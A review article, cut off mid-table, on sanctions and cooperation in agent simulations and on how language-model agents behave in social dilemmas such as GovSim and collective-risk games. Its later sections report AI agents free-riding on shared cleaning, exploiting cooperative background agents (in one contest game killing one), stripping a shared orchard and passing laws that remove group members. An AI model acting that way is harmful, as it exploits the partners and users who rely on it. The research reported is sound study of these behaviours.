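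Suppose 60 agents are still alive on level 30, each with an attack value of 60 and a defence value of 50 (invented numbers). If 45 fight, 5 defend and 10 cower, the total attack is 2,700 and the enemy survives. At full strength it deals 4,500 damage, less the 250 that the defenders block, which leaves 4,250, or 85 for each of the 50 agents who fought or defended. The ten who cowered lose nothing and regain 10 health each. If they had fought, the total attack would have been 3,300 and the enemy would have died before it could strike.

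### A contract and a chair

After a victory, the agents exchange reports about one another's reputations and can vote to remove their leader, called the chair. A chair can serve for up to 30 levels. The agents also vote on a contract that sets thresholds for health, stamina, attack and defence. An agent above all four thresholds must fight or defend, whichever the contract specifies, and the other agents may cower.

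The enemy leaves swords, shields and potions, but not enough for everyone. The chair gives the best items to agents with a high reputation, which they earn mainly by fighting, and can deny loot to an agent that broke the contract. According to the paper, the chair withholds loot if the offender's reputation is *above* a threshold. This is presumably a mistake, because it would punish only the more reliable offenders.

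### Three ways to set the length

Blackledge and colleagues compared three rules for how many levels an offender goes without loot.

Under the fixed rule, every offence brings the same exclusion. The health-adjusted rule starts from a given length and can lengthen or shorten it by one level, depending on the offender's health. If the group's average health is 700 with a standard deviation of 150, an offender with at least 850 gets a longer exclusion and one with 550 or less gets a shorter one. Under the graduated rule, each new offence adds one level, up to a maximum.

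An agent that offends three times under the graduated rule is excluded for one level, then two, then three. It misses six levels of loot in total but can collect equipment between exclusions. An agent that misses six levels in a row falls further behind because the enemy's resilience rises by about 300 over those levels.

These two agents haven't behaved equally badly, though. The fixed rule imposes a six-level exclusion for a single offence, so three offences would bring eighteen levels. The graduated rule is therefore more lenient as well as more gradual, and comparing it with the fixed rule mixes the two effects.

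### How far the groups got

Each group had 30 selfless, 30 collective and 30 selfish agents. Blackledge and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times for every length and measured the average level reached. They also tried each rule with exclusions that survived a change of chair and with exclusions that a new chair cancelled. They report survival as curves, without a table of averages, but describe the shapes:

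| | Best length if exclusions persist | Best length if new chairs cancel them | Effect of longer settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | 4 levels | 2 levels | Survival falls |
| **Health-adjusted** | Start at 4 | Start at 1 | Survival falls when the start is above 6 |
| **Graduated** | Maximum of 5 | Little difference | Survival stays level |

Without exclusion, agents who cowered took equipment that others would have used, and the groups did badly. Persistent fixed exclusions of seven levels or more left too few agents with swords and shields, and the groups did about as badly. Long exclusions did less harm when new chairs cancelled them, because many offenders then served only part of their term.

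According to the paper's abstract, graduated sanctions outperform the alternatives, but in the results they do so only when the group sets too long an exclusion. When the chosen length is too short, the health-adjusted rule does best because it can extend the exclusion. All three rules work equally well if the group picks the best length.

That could still be an advantage because, as Blackledge and colleagues point out, a group in danger can't run repeated trials to find out that four levels is best.

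Part of the advantage is arithmetic, however. The horizontal axis shows the length of every exclusion under the fixed rule but only the maximum under the graduated rule. At a setting of 10, a first offence brings ten levels of exclusion under the fixed rule and one under the graduated rule. To receive a ten-level exclusion under the graduated rule, an agent must already have served 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 of the pit's 60 levels. Raising the maximum from 5 to 10 therefore changes little, and survival would stay flat even if punishment never changed agents' behaviour.

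### Do the agents learn from punishment?

Blackledge and colleagues suggest that graduated sanctions may also encourage agents to take part, since they give agents time to adopt a better strategy. But the paper describes no rule that makes punished agents less likely to cower. How equipment is distributed could explain all the benefits it reports. Short exclusions keep some swords from agents who won't use them, while longer ones also keep swords from agents who might.

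Exclusion could even make cowering legitimate, because an agent that gets no swords or shields may drop below the contract's thresholds for attack and defence and no longer have to fight.

Agents that weighed up the penalty could produce a different ranking. In the level 30 example, cowering saved an agent 85 health and restored 10, a gain of 95. Suppose missing one level's loot is as bad for it as losing 40 health, and it compares only its immediate gain with its next exclusion:

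| | Cost of first offence | Cost of second | Cost of third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed, 4 levels** | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| **Graduated** | 40 | 80 | 120 |

The fixed rule deters this agent immediately, while the graduated rule lets it gain from two offences first. A fixed exclusion of ten levels would work as well as one of four, and neither would harm the group, because no agent would trigger either. Long exclusions are harmful in the pit because agents keep incurring them.

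A simulation whose agents adapt is a better test of whether graduated sanctions change behaviour. In *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*, Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024) let learning agents explore a common-resource game under different policies, and found that graduated sanctions emerged when a simulated planner chose the policy. This suggests that graduated sanctions can be useful when agents respond to them, at least in a game about overuse, but the pit also requires agents to risk their lives for the others.

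### Graduated sanctions in forests and fisheries

Ostrom (1990) drew the principle of graduated sanctions from long-lasting arrangements for sharing resources such as mountain meadows in Switzerland and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, compared her principles with later field studies. They coded 77 cases, of which 36 had clear information about both graduated sanctions and the outcome:

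| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Graduated sanctions present** | 13 | 7 |
| **Graduated sanctions absent** | 4 | 12 |

Communities with graduated sanctions succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those without them. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap (p = 0.019). But a community without graduated sanctions may have had fixed ones or none, so these figures don't show that raising penalties step by step works better than keeping them constant. Successful communities may also have differed in other ways.

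The link was much stronger when monitors used the resource themselves or answered to its users. Of the communities with such monitors, 27 of 28 succeeded, compared with 2 of 10 without them. Enforcement seems to matter too. Cox and colleagues describe three Indian communities that all had graduated penalties for misusing their forests, but only the one that applied them strictly succeeded.

Some communities manage with few sanctions. *Taking sanctioning seriously*, a study of European commons over several centuries, found that commoners who could govern themselves used fewer sanctions, mainly to protect their most vulnerable resources. It concludes that graduated sanctions seem less important than Ostrom suggested. Cox and colleagues also cite research on water management in Zimbabwe, where people preferred long negotiations to penalties.

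Unlike these field studies, the simulation can vary the length of exclusion while keeping everything else the same. Its results are consistent with Ostrom's view that a group can do well by starting with a mild penalty. But monitoring, which seems to be the more important condition in the field, is hardly a problem in the pit, because the experiments don't include false reports.

### Expelling people from a group

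In human experiments, the threat of exclusion can change behaviour before anyone is excluded. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005), groups of 16 people played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each person received 10 experimental dollars per round, and every dollar someone contributed paid 0.2 dollars to each member of the group.

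Without expulsion, average contributions fell from 67 percent of the money in the first round to 8 percent in the last. When the same people then played a version in which half the members could vote someone out permanently, contributions started at 83 percent and rose to nearly 98 percent by round 12. Average earnings were also higher, even counting those expelled.

Expelling a member cost each remaining member about 1.20 dollars per round, assuming the expelled member would have kept contributing the average of just over 6 dollars paid in the last round before expulsion. The groups still gained overall because they seldom carried out the threat. Across all the expulsion games, they expelled fewer than three members on average. Members could see how many votes they had received, and those who had received some tended to contribute more in the next round. A failed vote therefore served as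 a warning without losing the group a contributor, much like the mild first step of a graduated sanction.

The threat didn't build lasting trust, though. Contributions dropped sharply in the last round, when nobody could vote any more.

### Coming back after exclusion

*Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma* (Solda and Villeval, 2020) tested temporary exclusion, which is closer to the rules in the pit. Groups of four shared an account with 20 units for each active member. In each of 20 periods, a member could withdraw up to 20 units, and each active member earned 0.4 for every unit left in the account. Two votes excluded a member, who then received 10 units per period.

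If nobody withdraws anything, each member earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one member takes 20 and the others take nothing, each of the others earns 0.4 × 60 = 24. Excluding this complete free rider would leave their earnings at 24, because the account would start with only 60 units. If the member had taken only 10, each of the others would have earned 28, and exclusion would reduce their earnings by 4 each.

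Some groups had no exclusion, some had exclusions of one or three periods, and some voted on a length of up to three:

| | Average withdrawal | New exclusions per period | Average earnings, including excluded members |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No exclusion** | 16.9 | – | 21.9 |
| **One period** | 10.1 | 0.88 | 21.6 |
| **Three periods** | 5.0 | 0.33 | 22.6 |
| **Length chosen by vote** | 7.3 | 0.43 | 22.5 |

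(The withdrawals are for groups with at least three active members.)

People withdrew less when they could be excluded for longer, but average earnings didn't differ significantly from those without exclusion. Judging from the earnings, members spent 22 to 23 percent of their time excluded in all three exclusion conditions, and this offset the gain from better cooperation. A group that needed everyone present to survive might have done worse with exclusion than without it.

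When groups chose how long exclusions lasted, they voted for longer ones for people who had repeatedly taken more than the average. The result resembled graduated sanctions, though no rule required them.

People's reactions to being excluded depended on whether the group could choose the length of the exclusion. When one period was the only option, 43 percent of those who returned voted to exclude all the other active members. When the group chose one period but could have chosen three, only 8 percent did. When the group chose three periods, 46 percent did. Solda and Villeval interpret a short exclusion as a sign of forgiveness when a longer one was possible.

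This supports a mild first penalty, for a reason unrelated to swords and shields. It also suggests that the longer exclusions in later steps may provoke revenge, although the people who received them were often the worst free riders to begin with.

Agents in the pit vote to remove the chair if too many of the agents they trust have broken the contract. They don't retaliate against a chair for excluding them. Blackledge and colleagues could add a rule that makes an agent more likely to vote against a chair after a long exclusion. If new chairs cancelled their predecessors' sanctions, such votes would shorten the exclusions that provoked them.

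## Do trained agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners?

When a group expels a free rider, the agent that replaces it has usually learned its behavior in a different group. Researchers often test learning agents only with the partners they trained with, but agents that do very well in such tests can still fail with unfamiliar partners.

### Two good conventions that clash

Suppose two groups of riders learn to steer around rocks on a vehicle that turns only if everyone steers the same way. Riders in group A learn to pass every rock on the left, and riders in group B learn to pass on the right. Both conventions are equally good, and each group avoids every rock. If one rider from each group shares a vehicle, they hit every rock:

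| Rocks avoided | Partner from A | Partner from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Rider from A** | 100% | 0% |
| **Rider from B** | 0% | 100% |

Testing each group separately produces only the two 100% cells, so it can't show whether the riders have learned to coordinate or merely share a habit.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) includes a world in which players earn a reward only if they settle on the same colour. Any colour earns the reward, so a group's choice is arbitrary.

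A flexible rider that switches sides after a crash would hit only one rock with a partner that never switches. But two riders that both switch after every crash would keep choosing opposite sides. If each switches with probability 0.5, they hit two rocks on average before they choose the same side. Flexibility therefore helps only if the rider accounts for how its partner adapts.

### Placing agents among strangers

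Melting Pot tests for private habits by giving trained agents new partners in a familiar world. It calls the physical part of the world, such as the map, objects and rules, the substrate. The other agents that live there are the background population. A test works like this:

1. Researchers train a group of agents on the substrate, by any method, without letting them meet the background population.
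2. They freeze the agents, which stops any further training. The agents can still respond to what they see during a game.
3. They fill some of the places in the game with these agents, called focal agents, and the rest with background agents.
4. They run the game and average the rewards of the focal agents only.

A resident test measures whether a majority of focal agents keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar background agents are present. In a visitor test, the focal agents are the minority and have to adapt to the background agents.

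In one visitor test from Agapiou and colleagues, the visitors can benefit from fitting in. A field has 348 berry plants in three colours, and a berry ripens faster if more plants share its colour. Four visitors, the focal agents, join twelve agents that plant green berries. A red berry is worth 2 to the visitors and any other berry 1.

When all the berries are unripe and the colours are evenly mixed, about 0.2 berries ripen per step, each worth an average of 1.33 to a visitor. If every plant is green, about 0.6 ripen per step, each worth 1. This raises the crop's value from about 0.27 to about 0.61 per step, so the visitors gain by accepting green, although they would prefer an all-red field.

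The method also penalizes a fixed division of labour, because researchers draw the focal agents at random. Suppose seven agents train together in Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. Three learn only to clean, and four learn only to pick. If researchers draw seven players from this group, with repeats allowed, they get fewer than three cleaners 36 percent of the time. A universalization test fills every place with copies of one agent. Neither type would collect any apples in this test, because the cleaners don't pick and no apples grow without cleaning.

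Most background agents are learning agents too. Their designers reward them for particular behaviours, then combine these with short hand-written rules. One background agent in Cleanup, for example, cleans only while others are cleaning. The tests therefore cover the kinds of stranger the designers thought of.

### Turning rewards into scores

Rewards in different worlds aren't comparable, so researchers put them on a common scale:

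score = (focal reward − lowest reward) ÷ (highest reward − lowest reward)

The lowest reward usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and the highest from an exploiter, an agent trained directly on the test scenario. If the random agent earns 10, the exploiter 60 and the focal agents 35, the score is 0.5.

This scale can make poor agents look good. In Coins, where agents lose points when a partner takes their coins, the random agent does extremely badly. As a made-up example, if the random agent earns −100 and the best agent earns 5, an agent that earns 0 scores 0.95. Agapiou and colleagues found high scores in Coins even though none of their agents had learned to cooperate there.

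The upper end of the scale is also unreliable. In one Cleanup test, the exploiter did no better than random play because it was another selfish learner in a world that requires cooperation. In one kitchen test, the random agent beat all the trained agents because it stayed out of the competent background cooks' way, while the trained agents interfered with them.

### Early results

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues tested three learning methods in about 85 scenarios across 21 simulated worlds, called substrates. They used each method to train selfish agents and, except in purely competitive worlds, prosocial agents that shared their rewards.

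In a world based on the Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial versions, which were trained to care about the group, did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had trained only among cooperators and hadn't learned when to stop trusting a partner, so defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, by contrast, prosocial training got agents to clean the river, and only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play.

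Melting Pot 2.0, released in 2022, has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Of the three methods, the one that had ranked last now ranked first. Agapiou and colleagues think this is mainly because it gained a component that rescales rewards during training, which the earlier winner already had. If so, the first ranking partly reflected a technical detail rather than social ability. The researchers also warn that they hadn't tuned any of the methods carefully.

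### A contest won by hand-written policies

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition held in 2023. The competition used Cleanup, the berry field, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma and a world called Territory: Rooms, where nine players earn rewards by painting walls in their own colour and can break into one another's rooms.

During development, 73 teams submitted agents. In the final, 23 teams competed on 51 scenarios that the organisers had held back. Eight teams scored above 1, which meant they had beaten the best baseline from Melting Pot 2.0. The strongest entries included learning agents with specially designed rewards, agents trained to maximise a shared reward, and policies written entirely by hand.

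A hand-coded entry won the contest. Trivedi and colleagues explain that the rules of these worlds were fairly easy to understand, so programmers could watch their agents play and fix the agents' mistakes. The organisers suggest that trained agents might have an advantage in more complicated worlds.

The winning policy for Cleanup assigns roles after the game has started, so a random draw can't leave the group without cleaners. The focal agents line up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water become cleaners while the others pick apples. A cleaner switches to picking if it sees enough other players in the water.

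In Territory: Rooms, the same team's agents begin with a fixed sequence of turning and firing a paint beam. If a neighbour doesn't perform the sequence, it must be a background agent, and the focal agents treat it as an opponent. A private habit like this usually makes it harder to cooperate with strangers, but here it helped the agents tell strangers from teammates.

The organisers wanted agents that pursue their own goals in ways that also benefit others, yet they ranked teams only by the focal agents' rewards. High-scoring teams, especially those with hand-written policies, often left the background agents with low rewards. In one game, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. In a Cleanup test where background agents would clean if a focal agent started, focal agents started cleaning and then ate apples while the background agents kept cleaning.

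The top two teams also owed their places to excellent results in a few worlds and did very badly in others. In hindsight, the organisers would have ranked teams within each world and used several measures of welfare. They suspect that the final scenarios were too similar to the practice ones, which would make the scores weaker evidence of how agents cooperate with truly unfamiliar partners.

### Scoring well at others' expense

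The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why a focal agent's own reward can be misleading. Suppose a visitor meets the same partner ten times, with the same payoffs as the two riders who could pedal or rest (3 each, 1 each, or 4 and 0). The contest included partners who always cooperate and partners who defect permanently after a single defection. The totals, with the visitor's first, would be:

| | Partner always cooperates | Partner retaliates permanently |
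|---|---|---|
| **Visitor always cooperates** | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| **Visitor always defects** | 40, 0 | 13, 9 |

Defecting raises the visitor's score with the unconditional cooperator, although the pair's total falls from 60 to 40, but lowers it with the retaliating partner. When tests include both types of partner, defecting earns a higher average score than cooperating if more than about 63 percent of partners cooperate unconditionally. A high score may therefore depend on how many unconditional cooperators the designers included.

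Leibo and colleagues also found that background agents scored higher on average when they played with prosocial agents, which tended to score lower themselves. Ranking agents by their effect on others would therefore have given quite different results from the main ranking.

Such a ranking would have its own weakness, because an agent could rank high by letting everyone exploit it. The average reward can also hide inequality among the background agents. In a world based on the game of Chicken, prosocial agents greatly raised the background agents' average reward but made their rewards slightly less equal, probably because not every background agent found a prosocial one to exploit. A fair test of cooperation has to measure both an agent's own reward and its effect on the others.

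### Adapting to hidden rules

Melting Pot tests agents with new partners in a familiar environment. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) changes the environment as well. It adds random maps and hidden rules to Cleanup and to Harvest, where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby.

In their version of Cleanup, an agent needs to pick up two tools in the right order to treat a particular kind of waste. Seven of the 16 ordered pairs of tools work, which gives 16 × 15 × … × 10 = 57,657,600 possible sets of rules. In their version of Harvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine its value and how fast another grows in its place. The map and rules stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps.

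The researchers tested teams of five language-model agents, using eight models. They didn't test any agents trained by reinforcement learning, and they describe training agents to adapt to these worlds as an open challenge. The agents wrote notes to themselves between trials, and the surrounding software recorded what each agent had discovered.

Most models adapted to the new Cleanup rules quickly. Three of the eight show the range:

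| | Exploring, first trial | Exploring, later trials | First apple, first trial | First apple, later trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 31% of steps | 1% | step 157 | step 47 |
| **GPT-6-Sol** | 30% | 3% | step 145 | step 74 |
| **Qwen3.5-4B** | 15% | 10% | step 390 | step 257 |

The agents also adapted to one another, but often by doing less of the shared work. To measure how widely a team shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculated an effective number of cleaners, 1 ÷ (s₁² + … + s₅²), where each s is one agent's share of the cleaning. The number is 5 if all five agents clean equally, and 2.5 if one does 60 percent of the cleaning and the others do 10 percent each. It fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, which was still learning how the tools worked.

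A falling number can also mean that agents have sensibly specialised. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4 31B kept total cleaning high. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which looks like free riding. In Harvest, every team eventually stripped the orchard bare.

The researchers then put five different models in one team. In Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning and earned far less than it had among copies of itself. The mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except the Claude Opus 5.5 team. The models that cleaned least gained most from being in the mixed team, so a ranking by individual reward would have favoured free riders over the agent that kept the river clean.

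Adapting well to unfamiliar partners can mean giving up on cooperation. In Harvest, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped leaving apples to regrow and wrote in a note, "Apples held back mostly go to others". This was a reasonable response to its partners, because a lone agent can't protect an orchard that four others are stripping.

These comparisons use only three sampled sets of rules per world, out of tens of millions, so small differences between models may not appear with other sets.

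### Learning a community's norms

A newcomer may also need to work out which behaviour a group expects. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a gridworld, such as a café or a shop, with five to nine scripted agents governed by an unstated rule. The newcomer has to finish an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving.

The 50 possible rules are all arbitrary, so that prior knowledge of manners doesn't help a language model. A community might require a zigzag queue, forbid a certain door or allow movement only on particular turns. The environment lets an agent break the rule, but then marks the agent for one step with a red cross that everyone can see.

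The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule. It then has to apply its final belief in new episodes, without further learning, both on the same map and on a different one. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes its errand without a single violation. The success rates, in percent, include reinforcement learning agents that trained separately on each rule for a million steps:

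| | Same map | New map |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| **Best reinforcement learning agents** | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule** | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| **Best human attempts** | 88.0 | 88.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a rule once it knew it, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule. The reinforcement learning agents had little success and lost most of it on a new map, which suggests that they had learned routes more than rules. The human result uses the best attempt at each of 25 rules, so it shows that the tasks are possible but doesn't measure how well an average person would do.

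The language models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others break the rule, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that it had to keep its distance from agents of another social group. It watched other agents make 173 moves that broke this imaginary rule without any penalty, but revised its belief only after it received a penalty itself. Human participants more often reported that they relied on watching others, either alone or together with their own mistakes.

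A newcomer's slow learning also worsens the other agents' results. When the newcomer ran on a weaker model, the others took longer to reach their goals and earned less.

Li and colleagues tried to teach the missing skill to a small language model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The best training had the model both choose permitted actions and judge whether other agents' actions broke the rule. This raised its success on new rules of a familiar type from 0 to 13.7 percent, but the model still hardly revised its beliefs after watching others.

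However, an agent can learn a norm without learning to cooperate. In NormGym, the newcomer loses reward for each violation, so it has a selfish reason to comply once it knows the rule. The rules are also arbitrary, whereas in a social dilemma some norms help a group and others harm it. If nobody on a shared vehicle pedals, a newcomer good at picking up local norms would learn to rest too.

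## Do language-model agents cooperate in these dilemmas?

A newcomer that runs on a language model has habits from its training, regardless of what it later learns from the group. In social dilemmas, these habits often lead it to cooperate, but not always where cooperation helps. In recent experiments, some models contributed to preventing a disaster that couldn't happen. Another model usually contributed its share in the first nine of ten rounds and then stopped, so its group just missed the target.

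### From text to action

Before each decision, a program sends the model the rules and the history of the game as text. The model replies in text, and the program searches the reply for a move, such as a final line stating a contribution. The reply may also be a message to the other players or a strategy for the whole game.

A model's reply may reflect its training text and instructions as well as the payoffs. To separate these influences, researchers have to change the payoffs and the wording one at a time.

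### Five fishers and one lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month works like this:

1. Every agent privately chooses how much to catch.
2. The program reveals all the catches.
3. The agents discuss whatever they like.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fish never recover. Starting from a full lake, the agents can take 10 tons each every month, for a total of 120 tons each over the 12-month game. If they take 20 tons each in the first month, they empty the lake and catch nothing more.

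Two other versions use the same arithmetic with different stories, one about shepherds on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. In each simulation, all five agents run on copies of one model, as *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains. Each model played every version five times:

| | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 53% | 9.3 |
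| **Claude 3 Opus** | 47% | 6.9 |
| **GPT-4 Turbo** | 40% | 6.6 |
| **Qwen-110B** | 20% | 4.5 |
| **GPT-4** | 7% | 3.9 |
| **Eight other models** | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The reasons for their failures are more useful.

Part of the problem seems to have been calculation. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without group discussion, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Adding a sentence to the agents' memory that stated how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink made groups last four months longer on average. The researchers call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the agents a limit they would otherwise have had to calculate, so the improvement may come from help with arithmetic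 as much as from moral reasoning.

Discussion also reduced overuse. Among the four most successful models, agents overused the resource by 22 percent more when they couldn't talk (the paper's introduction gives 21 percent). In most conversations, they agreed on a sustainable limit, but nothing forced them to respect it. When the researchers added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit, the survival rate of GPT-4o groups fell from 53 to 33 percent.

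### Laws for a shrinking lake

The latest follow-up appears to be Rehm's fishery simulation from September 2026, where agents write laws as short programs and vote on them. It uses eight newer models and adds a need for food. An agent that catches fewer than 7 units in a round must draw on its savings, and it drops out when they run out.

With plenty of fish and no laws, 72.5 percent of groups had at least one agent left after all 12 rounds. That is higher than GPT-4o's 53 percent in GovSim, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because GovSim's agents couldn't starve and its averages include the pasture and the river, where models did worse than in the fishery.

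In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it yields only 28 units per round, exactly enough for four agents but short of the 35 that five need. A group can survive by removing a member or living on savings, but only 2.5 percent of groups with laws lasted without anyone starving.

Letting the models reason at length before they answered raised this to 27.5 percent. So did giving the group a treasury of 100 units, which is enough to cover a shortfall of 7 units for 14 rounds. Longer reasoning made agents better at passing harsh laws, and all eleven successful groups in that condition removed members. The treasury mostly made such laws unnecessary, and ten of the eleven successful groups that had one kept all five members.

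### Strategies for hundreds of players

Asking a model for a move in every round is expensive in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked models for complete strategies instead:

1. The model receives the rules and an instruction to be collective (for example, "altruistic") or selfish (for example, "opportunistic").
2. It describes a strategy in words.
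3. The same model turns the description into code.
4. The code plays the game without consulting the model again.

The code can respond to how many other players cooperated in earlier rounds, but not to which ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 collective and 512 selfish strategies for each of three games. The researchers then formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players for games of 20 rounds.

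In the public goods game, the program doubles all contributions and divides them equally. Gemini's strategies did well even in entirely selfish groups, because many of its selfish strategies still cooperated. With Claude and GPT, the group's total fell sharply when only about 40 percent of the strategies were collective.

In the common-pool game, each player takes either a restrained share of the stock or twice as much. If everyone takes double from a full stock, nothing is left to grow back. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four. In groups of 64, even its collective strategies reached only half the possible score, while those of Claude and GPT still did well. So a model that looks safe in one game or group size may not be safe in another.

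Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The scores below run from 0 for the lowest total a group can earn to 100 for the highest:

| | Public goods | Threshold game | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collective users, groups of 4** | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| **Collective users, groups of 64** | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| **Score, groups of 4** | 65 | 57 | 91 |
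| **Score, groups of 64** | 4 | 23 | 15 |

Cooperation can survive in small groups because chance sometimes puts only collective users together. If half the users are collective, this happens in about one in 16 groups of four. Those groups do well, and others copy them. A group of 64 almost always includes selfish users who can exploit the collective ones. The simulation assumes that users can see one another's payoffs and switch assistants freely, but real users may stay with a familiar assistant even when another would earn them more.

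### Four contributors can be worse than none

In the threshold game, a player who doesn't contribute keeps 1 point, and everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes. Unlike in the collective-risk dilemma, missing the target brings no random disaster, only the loss of this benefit. With ten players, five contributors are enough:

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each other player gets | Group total |
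|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 25 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| 10 | 2 | – | 20 |

Four contributors leave the group worse off than none, because they give up their contributions and nobody receives the benefit. A fifth raises the group's total from 6 to 25, and each further contributor lowers it by 1. The contribution rate is therefore a poor measure of success, since the group does worse at 40 percent than at 0 and worse at 100 percent than at 50.

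This also explains why the simulated groups of 64 scored 23, which is no better than if nobody had ever contributed. A group of that size with no contributions scores 24, because the lowest possible total comes from narrowly missing the threshold.

Some excess contribution is reasonable when players can't coordinate, since none knows whether five others will contribute. If each of the ten players contributes independently with the same probability, the expected total is highest, at about 22, when that probability is around three quarters. Players who can see that eight people contributed last round have less reason to all contribute again.

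### Paying to prevent an impossible disaster

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether models respond to the stakes at all. They used the collective-risk game that Milinski and colleagues ran with people, in which six players with 40 units each must pay a total of 120 over ten rounds. Groups made up of one model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels, from 0 to 100 percent:

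| | Units paid per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target, all risks | Average payoff, all risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

A group that paid nothing when the risk was below 50 percent and exactly 120 units when it was above would average 25.5 units per player. The first four models paid roughly the same amount at every positive risk. A very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing everything, but caution can't explain paying when the risk is zero.

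Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Gemini's players ended up with four times as much because Grok's kept contributing after the fund was full. Qwen's players typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, for a group total of 6 × 18 = 108 units, 12 short of the target. At a risk of 90 percent, they would have done better by contributing nothing, as would the human groups that narrowly missed.

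To test how models respond to others, Huynh and colleagues put one model in a group with five scripted partners and calculated the response that would earn it the most:

- **Partners always pay 0:** pay nothing, because one player's 40 units can't reach 120.
- **Partners always pay 4:** pay nothing, because the partners will pay 200 units between them.
- **Partners always pay 2:** pay nothing if the risk is below 50 percent, and exactly 20 units if it is above.
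- **Partners start at 2 and then copy the group's average:** the same as for partners who always pay 2.

The models played the best response in only 186 of 1,000 games. In all 186, the best response was to pay 20 units, which was close to what most models usually paid.

This test is somewhat harsh, because the models didn't know that their partners followed scripts. A model may reasonably pay at first in the hope that others will join in. That excuse disappears once the fund is full or can no longer reach the target. From then on, the models paid these amounts per game:

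| | Partners always pay 0 | Partners always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Three models almost completely stopped wasting money, while Qwen and Grok continued. Faulty arithmetic may explain some of the waste, since the prompt listed past contributions but not their total. But arithmetic doesn't explain everything. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified whether paying or keeping the money would earn more, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

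Testing a model only with copies of itself can hide how fragile its success is. Gemini players contribute just enough to reach the 120-unit target if everyone else does the same, which leaves no margin for a partner who skips a round. Five Gemini players and one Qwen player typically contribute 5 × 20 + 18 = 118 units, 2 short of the target, and such groups reached it in 11 of 30 games.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents copying more successful models. When the whole population was a single group of six, Qwen spread most, because whoever pays least always keeps more than the others in its group. With 30 agents in random groups of six, an agent could also earn more than others by belonging to a successful group, and Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. This is consistent with the poor results that Willis and colleagues found in groups of 64, since here only the population grew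 and the groups stayed small.

### Five services on one server

A shared server can lead to overuse much as a lake does. In one experiment, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents request computing power to produce images, text, video, code and speech. The server has 20 units per round, and each agent can ask for between 2 and 8. If the requests add up to more than 20, the server multiplies each of them by (20 ÷ total)². An agent then receives:

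| | If it asks for 4 | If it asks for 8 |
|---|---|---|
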